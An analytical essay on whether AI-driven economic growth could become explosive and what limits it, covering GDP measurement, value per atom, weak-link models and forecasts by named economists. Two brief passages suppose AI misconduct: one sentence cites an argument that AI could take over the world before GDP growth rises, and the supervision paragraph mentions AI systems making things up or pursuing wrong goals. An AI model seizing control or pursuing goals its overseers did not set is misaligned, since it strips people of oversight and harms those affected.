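Computing has the same weakness to a much greater degree. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the computing used in notable AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given result by about two thirds each year. Together these give growth of more than tenfold a year, and improvements made after the main training run raise the figure to more than thirtyfold. Over ten years, growth of 4.5-fold a year would multiply the total by 3.4 million, while thirtyfold growth would multiply it by about 600 trillion.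 Anyone who adjusts for quality has to decide how much a better algorithm is worth, which is the problem that physical units were supposed to avoid.

Counting robots by the number of workers they could replace would solve the problem of size, but only for work that people can do. A machine that assembles molecules can't be counted this way, because no number of workers could do its job.

If the aim is to measure how well people live, Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose using the price that people put on their own safety. Economists infer this from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and scale it up to a "value of a statistical life". The better life is, the more people will pay to avoid losing it. With an adjustment for how much an extra dollar matters to them,

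growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones put these at 6.0%, 1% and 4.7%, so well-being rose by 2.3% a year. By this method, well-being rose more than fivefold over the period, compared with about a doubling by the usual one. This method automatically includes new goods, health and even freedom, but its result depends heavily on the interest rate. A rate four percentage points above that on US Treasury bills would mean that well-being had fallen by more than half.

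### Which ceilings depend on the measure

None of this affects ceilings measured in physical units, such as those set by waste heat, the speed of light and energy payback times. A given quantity of waste heat warms the planet by the same amount, whatever the energy is worth.

The Von Neumann growth rate also doesn't depend on how GDP is measured. In an economy growing at that rate, the output of every good rises by the same percentage, so GDP rises by that percentage too, whatever weight each good is given. The same is therefore true of Binder's estimate that an economy with today's methods could double in about a year. The argument fails once industries grow at different rates or new goods appear, so it doesn't cover the shift to heavy industry or later technology.

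Ceilings on the level of GDP are much less secure. The last section's estimate that an economy confined to Earth could grow 3,000-fold multiplied a 300-fold increase in energy, a physical quantity, by a tenfold increase in output per unit of energy, which depends on the index. The choice of measure matters far more for computing. Better software and chips might improve AI computing by a factor of 10^19. If output rose in proportion, that would allow 167 years of growth at 30% a year. If computing instead kept a constant 10% share of spending, chained output would rise only about 80-fold, enough for 17 years of growth at that rate.

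The 30% threshold refers to growth in GDP, which is an index. Trammell thinks robots could eventually copy themselves extremely fast, since some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. Yet he gives about even odds that real GDP growth will never exceed ten times its present rate, partly because slow-growing goods might come to make up most spending. Low GDP growth would therefore be poor evidence that the economy was changing little. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI could even take over the world before GDP growth sped up.

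## Could value keep growing after energy and matter stop?

After people had spread through space at the speed of light for ten thousand years, their supply of matter and energy could grow by only 0.03% a year, so 2% annual economic growth would have to come almost entirely from getting more value from each atom. Several writers have tried to show that such growth must also end by calculating how much value each atom would have to provide.

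### One world economy per atom

In *Limits To Growth*, Hanson (2009) supposes that the world economy keeps doubling every 15 years for ten thousand years. Those 667 doublings would multiply output by about 10^200. The galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, and there is little other matter within a million light-years. Each atom would therefore have to support about 10^130 economies as large as today's, or about 10^140 people at today's average living standard.

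Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reaches a similar conclusion from slower growth. Karnofsky (2021), in *This Can't Go On*, argues roughly as follows:

- If output grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times as large as it is today.
- People could reach at most about 10^70 atoms in that time.
- Each atom would therefore have to support more than one economy the size of today's entire world economy.
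- It is very unlikely that any arrangement of matter could be so valuable.
- Growth will therefore probably fall below 2% a year within 8,200 years.

The arithmetic is correct, since 1.02^8200 is about 3.3 × 10^70. Karnofsky's number of atoms is too high, but this hardly matters. He takes a high estimate of the galaxy's mass and treats all of it as hydrogen, although most of it is dark matter, which does not consist of atoms. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) puts the share of ordinary matter at 6.5%. Combined with the paper's estimate of the galaxy's mass, this gives about 10^68 atoms. The galaxy is also about 100,000 light-years across, so in 8,200 years people could reach only about 3% of it, if its matter formed an even disc. The two corrections bring the date forward by less than 400 years.

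The argument therefore depends on how much value an atom can support, and neither writer derives a limit on that from physics. Karnofsky can imagine each atom supporting several world economies, but only in a civilization that had changed far more than ours has in all of history.

### Value without more matter

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, replied on Econlib's blog (2009) that "economics is about value, not matter". He argued that if people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, a shortage of atoms need not stop anyone from having whatever they want. Growth of 1% or even 10% a year could continue forever inside simulations, which would not have to be accurate down to the atom.

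Growth often means using fewer resources than before, as the economics writer Noah Smith points out in a blog post. An email, for example, takes far less material to send than a letter and arrives sooner. *The Metaverse and (near-)infinite economic growth*, from the same blog, discusses virtual worlds as a way for growth to continue on a finite planet.

But emails and simulations still need some matter and energy. As one of Caplan's readers pointed out, computing power that makes one person's virtual world more detailed can't also run another person's mind. Moving into simulations might enormously raise the value of each atom, but steady growth requires a further increase of the same percentage every year. Hanson thinks films and video games already provide much of what virtual reality could offer. Sharper images and better stories would add to that, but by far less than the factor of 10^3000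 needed for an economy to double every century for a million years.

Another objection is that value per atom is a strange quantity. A reader of Karnofsky's essay compared it to dividing Jeff Bezos's fortune, then $200 billion, by his 78 organs. The answer is about $3 billion per organ, which sounds impossible only because a liver does not earn money by itself. Similarly, no single atom would have to contain an economy, because the atoms would only have to reach the total value together.

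This is a good reason to distrust the intuition that an economy per atom is absurd, but it doesn't show that total value is unlimited. That depends on how valuable a large collection of atoms could be.

### What an enormous income would be worth

If the population stopped growing, economic growth could continue only if income per person kept rising. Hanson asks how much someone would risk for an income 10^140 times subsistence level. For example, a woman living at subsistence level might choose between a guaranteed income 20 times higher, about today's world average, and a throw of 69 ten-sided dice. If every die showed a 1, she would get the enormous income, and otherwise she would stay poor. If her well-being rises with the square root of her income, she should throw the dice. Hanson thinks no experience could be good enough to justify such a bet, and concludes that living standards can't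 rise that far.

In his second post, *Robin's Atoms* (Econlib, 2009), Caplan imagined a universe with one inhabitant and a virtual reality machine in which anything he thinks of happens. He asked why this person's standard of living would not be infinitely higher than ours. Hanson replied that if it were, the man would be willing to give up half his income for any chance of using the machine, however small. Hanson doubted that anyone would.

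Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* describes a similar bet. Suppose people valued a single experience at 10^71 times the world's current annual output. A risk-neutral person should then accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and they all took this bet, there would still be about a 90% chance that they would all die.

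He then tries to imagine the best possible use of the galaxy. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of world output, that a "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person living a perfect year. He calculates that growth of 2% would reach this point in 9,150 years, but he uses ten times too many seconds in a year, and the correct figure is about 9,000. After another 1,200 years at 2%, each atom would need a year 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

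*This Can Go On, Pt. 2*, a reply to Karnofsky, objects that such bets give absurd results even for ordinary differences in income. Americans produce more than twice as much per person as Greeks, but few Greeks would accept a 50% chance of death to move to the United States. Output per person in modern America is about 50 times that of the Roman Empire, yet hardly anyone would accept a 50-in-51 chance of death to avoid living in ancient Rome. Well-being does not rise in proportion to income, and people have reasons to avoid death besides losing income.

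Hanson's bet does not involve death, and his square root allows for extra income to lose some of its appeal as income rises. But the result depends almost entirely on how quickly that appeal falls. As in the models of saving, a higher η means a faster fall. The table shows the smallest chance of winning that would make the dice a better choice than the certain 20-fold rise.

| How well-being rises with income | η | Smallest acceptable chance of winning |
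|---|---|---|
| With its square root (Hanson's example) | 0.5 | 1 in 3 × 10^69 |
| With its logarithm | 1 | 1 in 108 |
| Levels off | 1.5 | 78% |
| Levels off sooner | 2 | 95% |

Economists who model saving commonly use an η of one or more. At those values, an income of 10^140 times subsistence would be good but not unimaginably good, and nobody would take an extreme risk to get it. The dice example is therefore weak evidence that such incomes are impossible.

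The same values also make growth matter much less. If η is 1.5, someone with 20 times a subsistence income already has 78% of the well-being that unlimited income could add to subsistence. Output could then keep rising for thousands of years while life hardly improved. Karnofsky would not count this as 2% growth, because he means 2% more each year of whatever makes output valuable. GDP is a looser measure. A chained index could rise forever if fashion switched back and forth between two goods and production always followed the change in prices.

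A better argument against such incomes starts from Hanson's definition, under which a 10^−140 part of an income of 10^140 times subsistence would buy a subsistence living. At about 10^28 atoms per human body, the galaxy has enough matter for at most 10^42 bodies. Anyone with this income could buy all of that matter at subsistence prices with a negligible share of it. Since everyone else could too, they would bid up the price of matter until it was no longer cheap. So while people still want matter and its supply is limited, incomes can't rise this far when measured in food. They could do so only when measured in goods that need almost no matter.

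### More combinations than anyone could try

New goods of that kind would require new ideas, which some economists have argued are practically inexhaustible. In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, the economist Paul Romer counts the possible materials made from four of about a hundred chemical elements. He allows whole-number proportions from 1 to 10, with the smallest always 1, and finds about 330 billion recipes. His method counts each recipe 24 times, once for each order of the four elements, so the correct number is about 13 billion. Testing all of these at a thousand a day would still take 37,000 years, and most useful things have far more than four ingredients.

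In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) models economic growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. The number of combinations grows so fast that it stops being a constraint, and the long-run limit on growth becomes people's ability to turn promising combinations into something usable.

This means that physical limits still matter even if the supply of ideas seems unlimited, because testing ideas takes time, energy and equipment. If every atom in the galaxy could test a trillion recipes a second for ten thousand years, that would make about 10^93 tests, compared with about 10^10 for Romer's four-element mixtures. How much better the best recipe would be depends on how rare good ones are, and the table gives three hypothetical cases. In the first row, the value of the best recipe starts at zero after a single test.

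| Effect of testing ten times as many recipes | Best recipe after 10^93 tests, compared with 10^10 | Years of 2% growth this would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed amount to the value of the best one | 9 times as good | 110 |
| Doubles the value of the best one | 10^25 times as good | 2,900 |
| Multiplies the value of the best one by ten | 10^83 times as good | 9,700 |

Romer's count is compatible with every row. It shows that people will not run out of things to try, which is a good reason to doubt that invention is nearly finished, but not that the best ideas still to come are many times better than existing ones or that people could find them at a steady pace.

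### Finite, but perhaps enormous

Physicists think that any region of space has only a finite number of distinguishable states. If each state has a finite value, there must be a highest value. In a comment on Hanson's post, Toby Ord wrote that the finite number of states is a conjecture, though probably true. Even if it is true, he wrote, nobody knows how high the highest value is or how fast it rises with the size of the region. He added that some arrangements of matter might have infinite value.

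Sandberg and Manheim try to rule out infinite value. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, people can never reach anything that is now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away. A given region can also hold only a limited amount of information, so the number of possible states is finite. Any choice between states ranks one above another, and in a finite list the best state is only a finite number of steps above the worst.

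Sandberg and Manheim show that finite numbers can represent even the view that some things, such as a human life, are worth more than any quantity of lesser goods. Suppose the universe can hold at most nine units each of goods A, B and C. One unit of A is better than any possible amount of B and C, and one unit of B is better than any possible amount of C. Values of 100 for A, 10 for B and 1 for C give this ranking, because nine of B and nine of C add up to only 99. If the limit is M units of each, the values become (M + 1)², M + 1 and 1. The paper's own formula gives A a value of M² + 1, which is slightly too low, but the method works.

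Preferences between gambles are harder to bound, because someone might prefer even the tiniest chance of one outcome to the certainty of another. Sandberg and Manheim answer that, when making decisions, people should ignore any probability so low that no possible evidence could convince them the event had happened. They acknowledge that new physics could overturn their conclusion, but under current physics they give a good answer to Ord's suggestion of infinite value.

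They do not answer his point about the size of the limit. William Kiely, who discussed Karnofsky's essay online, thought this point important because a digital mind with a million times as much computing power might have far more than a million times as much well-being. He did not know whether the chance of this was nearer 10% or 90%. If value rose with the square of a mind's size, a mind 10^70 times as large would be 10^140 times as valuable. At 2% annual growth, value would take 16,300 years to multiply that much, compared with 8,100 years for a factor of 10^70. But a mind as large as the galaxy would think very slowly, because a signal would take about 100,000 years to cross it.

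Information is probably a better guide than atoms to how much could exist. *Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* (2009) notes that Hanson counts atoms to estimate how much information, or how many minds, people could create. According to *This Can Go On, Pt. 2*, a hydrogen atom can in theory store 4 million bits. That is far more than most people would guess, which is a reason to be wary of intuition here. But a 4-million-fold increase in value per atom would supply only about 770 years of growth at 2% a year.

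For the whole galaxy, Sandberg and Manheim calculate a maximum of 2.5 × 10^106 bits from the Bekenstein bound, a limit on how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. (Elsewhere they use a much higher figure of 10^134, which multiplies a limit for one cubic centimeter by the galaxy's volume.) The ceiling that follows depends on how value relates to information:

- If value is proportional to the number of bits, and today's economy counts as a single bit, output could grow by a factor of 2.5 × 10^106. At 2% a year this would take about 12,400 years.
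- If value could be as high as the largest number that the galaxy could store, the limit would have about 7.5 × 10^105 digits. Growth of 2% adds one digit every 116 years, so reaching the limit would take almost 10^108 years.

The second limit is finite but has no practical effect, since stars would burn out and matter would probably decay long before growth reached it. It is also a poor measure of value. Doubling a computer's memory squares the number of states it can be in, but nobody would pay the square of the price for it. Sandberg and Manheim themselves doubt that any sensible idea of value consists of storing large numbers. A limit proportional to the amount of information is more plausible, although nobody has shown that it is right.

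*This Can Go On, Pt. 2* also argues that a limit on value would be odd because it would require a constant of nature, like the speed of light, for the most value an atom can hold. But a limit doesn't require such a constant. If matter can be arranged in only a finite number of ways, at least one arrangement must be the best, just as a chess player with a finite number of legal moves must have at least one best move, whether or not a law of physics determines how good it is. The best arrangement of matter may still be far better than anything people have now.

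### From a finite ceiling to a growth rate

Sandberg and Manheim also try to show what a finite galaxy means for growth. They calculate the average growth rate over 100,000 years if people turned all of its mass into something valuable.

| What the galaxy becomes | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, at its 2007 price | 0.075% |
| People who each produce $1 million a year | 0.08% |
| People who each produce as much as the whole world does now | 0.1% |
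| People who each produce 10^100 dollars a year | 0.3% |

They start from $50 quadrillion, which they give as the present value of all future human output at today's level. It should be $5 quadrillion, because $100 trillion a year discounted at 2% is worth 50 times one year's output. Correcting this raises the first growth rate only from 0.075% to 0.077%.

In the last row, each person would produce 10^86 times as much as the whole world does now, yet growth would still average only 0.3% a year. The average would be just as low if the economy grew by 30% a year for several centuries and then hardly at all. The table is strong evidence against 2% growth for 100,000 years, but it provides almost no evidence about growth over the next 200 years.

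It also allows for what *This Can Go On, Pt. 2* calls the "simmer" scenario, in which growth slows in the coming millennia but remains significant. At 0.2% a year, output would take about 81,000 years to reach one present-day world economy per atom in the galaxy.

### How little the ceiling changes the date

The next table uses the earlier formula to calculate the time left before value reaches each of several ceilings. The ceiling in the last row is 10^100 times one world economy per atom in the galaxy.

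| Highest possible output, as a multiple of today's | Years at 2% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years if output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^57: one world economy per atom in the solar system | 6,600 | 500 | 189 |
| 10^70: one world economy per atom in the galaxy | 8,100 | 610 | 233 |
| 3 × 10^77: one of Karnofsky's perfect years per atom in the galaxy | 9,000 | 680 | 257 |
| 2.5 × 10^106: in proportion to the most information the galaxy can hold | 12,400 | 930 | 353 |
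| 10^170 | 19,800 | 1,490 | 565 |

Raising the ceiling on output by a factor of 10^100 lets growth continue for about 11,600 more years at 2% a year, 880 at 30%, and 332 if output doubles every year. If Karnofsky has underestimated the value of an atom by a factor of a trillion trillion, 2% growth would reach his limit only 2,800 years later. Sustaining 2% growth for a million years would require a ceiling about 10^8600 times today's output.

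The end dates for fast growth are too late when they are based on the whole galaxy, because nobody could reach most of it in a few centuries. Karnofsky makes the same generous assumption when he estimates that yearly doubling could last at most about 250 years and monthly doubling at most 20. With only the solar system's atoms, the limits would be 189 and 16 years.

In his follow-up, Karnofsky accepts that 2% growth for ten thousand years is possible in theory and says he never meant to offer a mathematical proof. He asks why anyone should expect it, given that growth this fast is only about two centuries old. If people learned to create vastly more value from the same matter, he thinks they would probably do it quickly and get close to the limit, rather than improve by 2% a year for thousands of years. This is a judgment about how discoveries would arrive, but it fits the models in which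 machines do the research.

The value each atom can support matters more to an economy growing 30% a year than to the argument about the next ten thousand years. If economic output rose only in step with energy use, that growth would require all of the Sun's energy after 117 years. If each atom in the solar system could support an economy the size of today's, it could last for 500 years.

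## What could hold growth far below the physical limits?

The Sun's output could support 30% annual growth for more than a century. Economists who doubt that growth will come anywhere near that rate expect some essential work to improve slowly and hold back everything else, and they seldom base their case on physics.

### Weak links

A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output, however fast other tasks improve. According to Conversable Economist (2026), the economist Michael Kremer took the idea partly from the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, so better engines would not have saved it.

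Let Y_i be the amount of task i that the economy performs, as a multiple of today's. Total output, also as a multiple of today's, is then

Y = [average of Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one task can replace another. Below one, the scarcer task holds back the whole. When σ is one half, both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (average of 1/Y_i)

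Suppose machines can do unlimited amounts of half of all tasks, while the rest stay at today's level. Then 1/Y_i is zero for the unlimited tasks and one for the others. The average is one half, so output only doubles. If machines can do unlimited amounts of 90% of tasks, the average is one tenth, and output rises tenfold. In general, if a share f of tasks stays at today's level, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)).

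This calculation assumes that all the people and equipment that used to do the automated tasks sit idle. Erdil and Besiroglu let them move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies the gain by a further 1/f. The table shows the gain when machines can do unlimited amounts of 90% of tasks.

| Elasticity of substitution | Nobody moves to the remaining tasks | Everyone and everything moves |
|---|---|---|
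| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | 215-fold | 2,150-fold |

A 2.7-fold gain over 15 years would mean growth of about 7% a year, and a 27-fold gain would mean about 25%. Growth therefore depends more here on whether former office workers could become nurses and electricians than on whether σ is 0.3 or 0.5.

The elasticity, σ, is also disputed. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily machinery can replace labor in the US economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume 0.3. They argue that such estimates overstate σ because firms that replace workers with machinery often do so by automating more tasks rather than by making do with less of a task. The argument is sound, but it gives only an upper limit on σ.

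With the assumed parameter value, even very capable AI can have small effects on output. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and an unlimited supply of it would raise output by less than 1%. If AI did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, estimated at a third of GDP, the formula gives a gain of only 19%. That figure assumes that the displaced office workers do no other work. If they moved into manual work and doubled the number of people doing it, with no extra machinery, the gain would be 48%.

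### Why spending moves to the slow sectors

When a good becomes plentiful and people can't easily substitute it for other goods, its price falls faster than its quantity rises. People then spend a growing share of their income on whatever is still scarce. Since each good's weight in GDP depends on its share of spending, measured growth falls toward the growth rate of the slow sectors.

Suppose an economy at first spends half its income on machine-made goods and half on services provided by people. Output of goods grows 30% a year, output of services grows 1%, and σ is one half.

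| Year | Share of spending on goods | Growth of total output over the next year | Total output, as a multiple of year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 13.7% | 1 |
| 5 | 22% | 6.2% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 7% | 2.7% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.4 |

Growth in factory output never slows. After 20 years the factories make 190 times as many goods as at the start, but people spend almost nothing on those goods.

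The economist William Baumol described this effect in 1967, and Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The paper notes that agriculture and manufacturing have often shrunk as a share of GDP because their productivity rose quickly. The same can happen within research. If AI makes hypotheses abundant but someone still has to run the experiments, the pace of research depends on how fast the experiments can be run.

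There is good evidence for this effect. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson found that uneven innovation across sectors had slowed US productivity growth, according to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. Computers are an even clearer case. A desktop now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing by about 2% a year. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income going to computers rose to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%.

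Erdil and Besiroglu accept that most inventions do not speed up growth, but think AI able to do most or all work would be an exception, because it would end the economy's dependence on human workers. The main disagreement is over whether it would end that dependence completely.

### How long the weak links could last

Jones and Tonetti estimate that US productivity growth since 1950 has depended mostly on extending machines to more tasks. They calculate that at least 87% of that growth would not have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if existing machines had kept improving.

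To measure automation, they asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, a step they call "heroic". By these estimates, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, so the historical basis of their forecast is fragile.

They then simulate two futures. If machines keep their lead of 3.6 points, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under steady growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the lead is 9.5 points, growth is about 6% in 2030 and almost 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks.

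If machines could never do 5% of tasks, unlimited output in the rest would raise total output only 3.6-fold, using Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of substitution between tasks and not counting any gain from workers moving to the remaining tasks. Growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Tasks that machines can never do therefore limit both the gain from AI and the later growth rate, while tasks that machines can't do yet only delay growth. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the two cases look the same for 75 years.

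The model is less informative about the eventual growth rate. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, long-run growth in income per person can settle at

g = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly new ideas lead to automation and so to more ideas. With Φ at 0.95 and population growth of 1%, growth eventually reaches 19% a year. It would be 9% if Φ were 0.90 and 32% if Φ were 0.97. Nobody can measure Φ that precisely.

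Critics mostly object to the use of past data. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that parameters estimated from the last 40 years or more may change once AI takes part in research. The model also treats ideas about AI like all other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. In the GATE model, where σ is about 0.6 by default, Potlogea and Ho found that even much tighter bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration within five years. Since they consider GATE's near-term growth figures implausible, this result is weak evidence against Jones and Tonetti's slower path.

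In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Under full automation, none of these links would depend on people. Some sector, such as energy or chipmaking, could still be the slowest, but the economy could invest in expanding it.

### The case against double-digit growth soon

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% in advanced economies "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline but stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, and they accept that a textbook growth model can produce double-digit growth. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through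 2033.

Growth of only 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years. Growth of 16.6% would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. A slow start raises the rate needed later. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% over the next ten for people to be twice as rich by year 15.

Checking whether a forecast implies an absurd level of output can catch careless forecasts, but a level that sounds absurd may still be possible. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of around 10% a year, which multiplies output 17-fold in 30 years. Besiroglu also uses such catch-up growth as a precedent in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, but the precedent is imperfect because poorer countries could copy technology that already existed.

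Moll and Imas then list five conditions that would all have to hold for double-digit growth:

- **Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.** An AI that can do a job in a test does not change output until firms reorganize around it, and they expect "long and variable lags".
- **People keep spending heavily on what machines make.** This is Baumol's effect. Spending could move to messy jobs that machines can't finish, to services that people value for human contact, or to goods that need scarce materials.
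- **Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.** Firms will not build factories if they expect no customers.
- **AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.** Jones gives a reason to take this seriously. In an economy of weak links, damage to one link, such as the financial system, can be very costly for all the others.
- **AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.** Otherwise growth would depend on adding more of the same machines.

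The last condition is too strict for an economy that is already fully automated. Binder estimates that such an economy could double in about a year with today's production methods if it reinvested everything. But the condition matters more over the next 15 years, because full automation itself requires new technology. The first two conditions are the hardest to get around. Even an AI that could do any job would have to spread through hospitals, building sites and government offices before it could change their output.

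### Which brakes would survive full automation?

Erdil and Besiroglu assessed nine objections to explosive growth and criticized many of them for lacking numbers. Jones and Tonetti have since supplied numbers for weak links, but several other objections still lack them. The table covers the main factors that could slow growth, including falling demand, which Erdil and Besiroglu did not assess separately.

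| Brake | What it limits | Does it survive full automation? | How likely is it to block explosive growth, according to Erdil and Besiroglu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks take machines much longer to learn | Timing | No | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Rate of technological progress | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Land and energy are scarce | Level | Yes | Unlikely |
| Regulation | Timing, or the level while the rules last | Yes | Unlikely |
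| AI is too unreliable to work without supervision | Level, until AI improves | No | Unlikely |
| People prefer human services | Level of measured output | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Demand falls | Timing | Possibly | Not assessed |

Erdil and Besiroglu also think it unlikely that faulty statistics would hide explosive growth, and very unlikely that physical limits or the record of earlier technologies would rule it out.

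Physical tasks could hold growth back because machines may learn to write and calculate long before they can rewire an old building. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's model by assuming that physical work takes ten million times as much computing as cognitive work. In his example, AI can take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

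These dates mean little. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10^22 operations a second, but the example uses 10^22 a year. Correcting this cuts the 92 years to about six. The example also has only half a million workers, and a larger workforce would make the date later again. His distinction between delay and permanent limits is more useful. Growing computer capacity eventually automates physical work if that work takes a finite amount of computing, but if machines can't do some essential physical task, people keep doing it forever. It is hard to believe that such a task exists, since human brains and bodies already do all these tasks with modest amounts of energy.

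Slow automation could still keep growth below 30% a year. A 10,000-fold rise in output averages 30% a year if it takes 35 years, but only 12% if it takes 80. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the longest the process could plausibly take, and that most of the gain would come at the end. If machines took over 1% of today's tasks each year, with σ at one half and nobody moving to other work, growth from automation would stay below 10% a year until about 11% of tasks were left, and would pass 30% only when about 4% were left. Decades of modest growth would therefore be weak evidence against a later explosion.

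Experiments could hold growth back because AI could think of them much faster than anyone could run them. If thinking and experiments each made up half of research, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one half between them, unlimited thinking would only double the pace of discovery. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies already have too little computing power for experiments, not too few researchers. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guesses that ten times as much computing power might make the Gemini program five times faster.

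More investment can relieve a shortage of computers, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Such delays would slow technological progress even under full automation, but they wouldn't slow the copying of existing machines. For this reason, Erdil and Besiroglu think growth could be explosive even if research yields less than hoped.

**Scarce land and energy.** Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. Even if output needed land in strict proportion, the economy could grow 30% a year for about 16 years before using all of it. Erdil and Besiroglu also make a cruder estimate from history. Growth has sped up roughly thirtyfold since the agricultural era, with one new bottleneck, when population growth stopped keeping up with output. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck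 before growth speeds up a further tenfold. They settle on a much lower figure after looking at particular resources, but a rule based on one past event can't justify much confidence either way.

**Regulation.** Governments could restrict the training of large AI models, keep AI out of courtrooms and hospitals, or limit the data used to train it. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such rules to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery, to keep its industrial technology at home, but smugglers got both workers and machines out.

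Limits on training would also have to get stricter over time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halves every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, a model that only a huge data center can train today would need 180 to 10,000 times less computing after a decade.

Regulation can slow growth without stopping AI. A rule that a person must approve each prescription or building plan creates a weak link, even where machines could do the work. Many professions already have such rules, and the rules do not require international agreement. But they limit output only in the countries that keep them, and the cost of keeping them would rise as other countries got richer.

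**Supervision.** If AI systems make things up or pursue the wrong goals, firms may have to keep people in charge of important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu say this could plausibly block explosive growth if people must still do a quarter of all tasks and σ is one third. Elsewhere they use the same figures to argue that a preference for human services would not block it, because output would still rise eightfold. Both claims can be true, since an eightfold rise is explosive only if it takes less than about eight years.

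Demand for human services could hold growth far below the physical limits. If customers want a human teacher or therapist, better AI can't supply one. Computers play better chess than any person, but human champions still earn money from tournaments. According to Empiricrafting, Imas thinks goods that people value because a human made them may have a large future.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the share of today's work that people would want only other people to do at 5% to 10%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.7 and workers can move freely between jobs, output could still rise between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold. With σ at 0.3, a 10% share would allow only a 27-fold rise. The share could also grow, since people with plenty of everything else might want more human attention than they can now afford. The preference for human work limits measured output more than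 it limits what machines can physically make.

Falling demand could hold growth far below the physical limits. Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI must create many jobs to fulfill its promise for the economy, because workers' income pays for consumption. Empiricrafting's interview with Imas covers two models in which AI could make growth negative.

The standard reply is that whatever firms earn from selling output is income for someone. If workers receive less of it, the owners of machines receive more, which they can spend on goods or further machines. But if owners expect weak sales, they may hold on to their money for a while, and output can fall even though the factories could produce more. Governments can counter this by spending more or by giving people money. A slump could therefore delay growth for years, but it would not limit growth permanently unless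 owners never wanted to invest or consume more.

### Several brakes at once

Several moderate obstacles could together hold growth far below the physical limits, even if none of them would do so alone. Suppose each of Moll and Imas' five conditions had a 70% chance of holding. If the conditions were independent, the chance that all five held would be 17%. If they always held or failed together, it would be 70%.

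Erdil and Besiroglu think such obstacles are strongly related. If large numbers of AI systems are very good at solving problems, they could find ways around scarce materials, slow research and unreliable software. If AI turns out to be less useful than growth models assume, firms will invest less in it, and governments will give up less by restricting it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, also links the obstacles, because when it is low, each task that still needs humans limits growth more.

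For this reason, they think it is unreasonable to put the chance of explosive growth this century below 20% if AI can do most or all of the economy's tasks. Moll and Imas' claim covers only the next 10 to 15 years and does not assume that such AI will have spread through the economy by then. Both judgments could be correct if the brakes mostly delay explosive growth.

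## What do forecasters expect, and how far can long-range forecasts be trusted?

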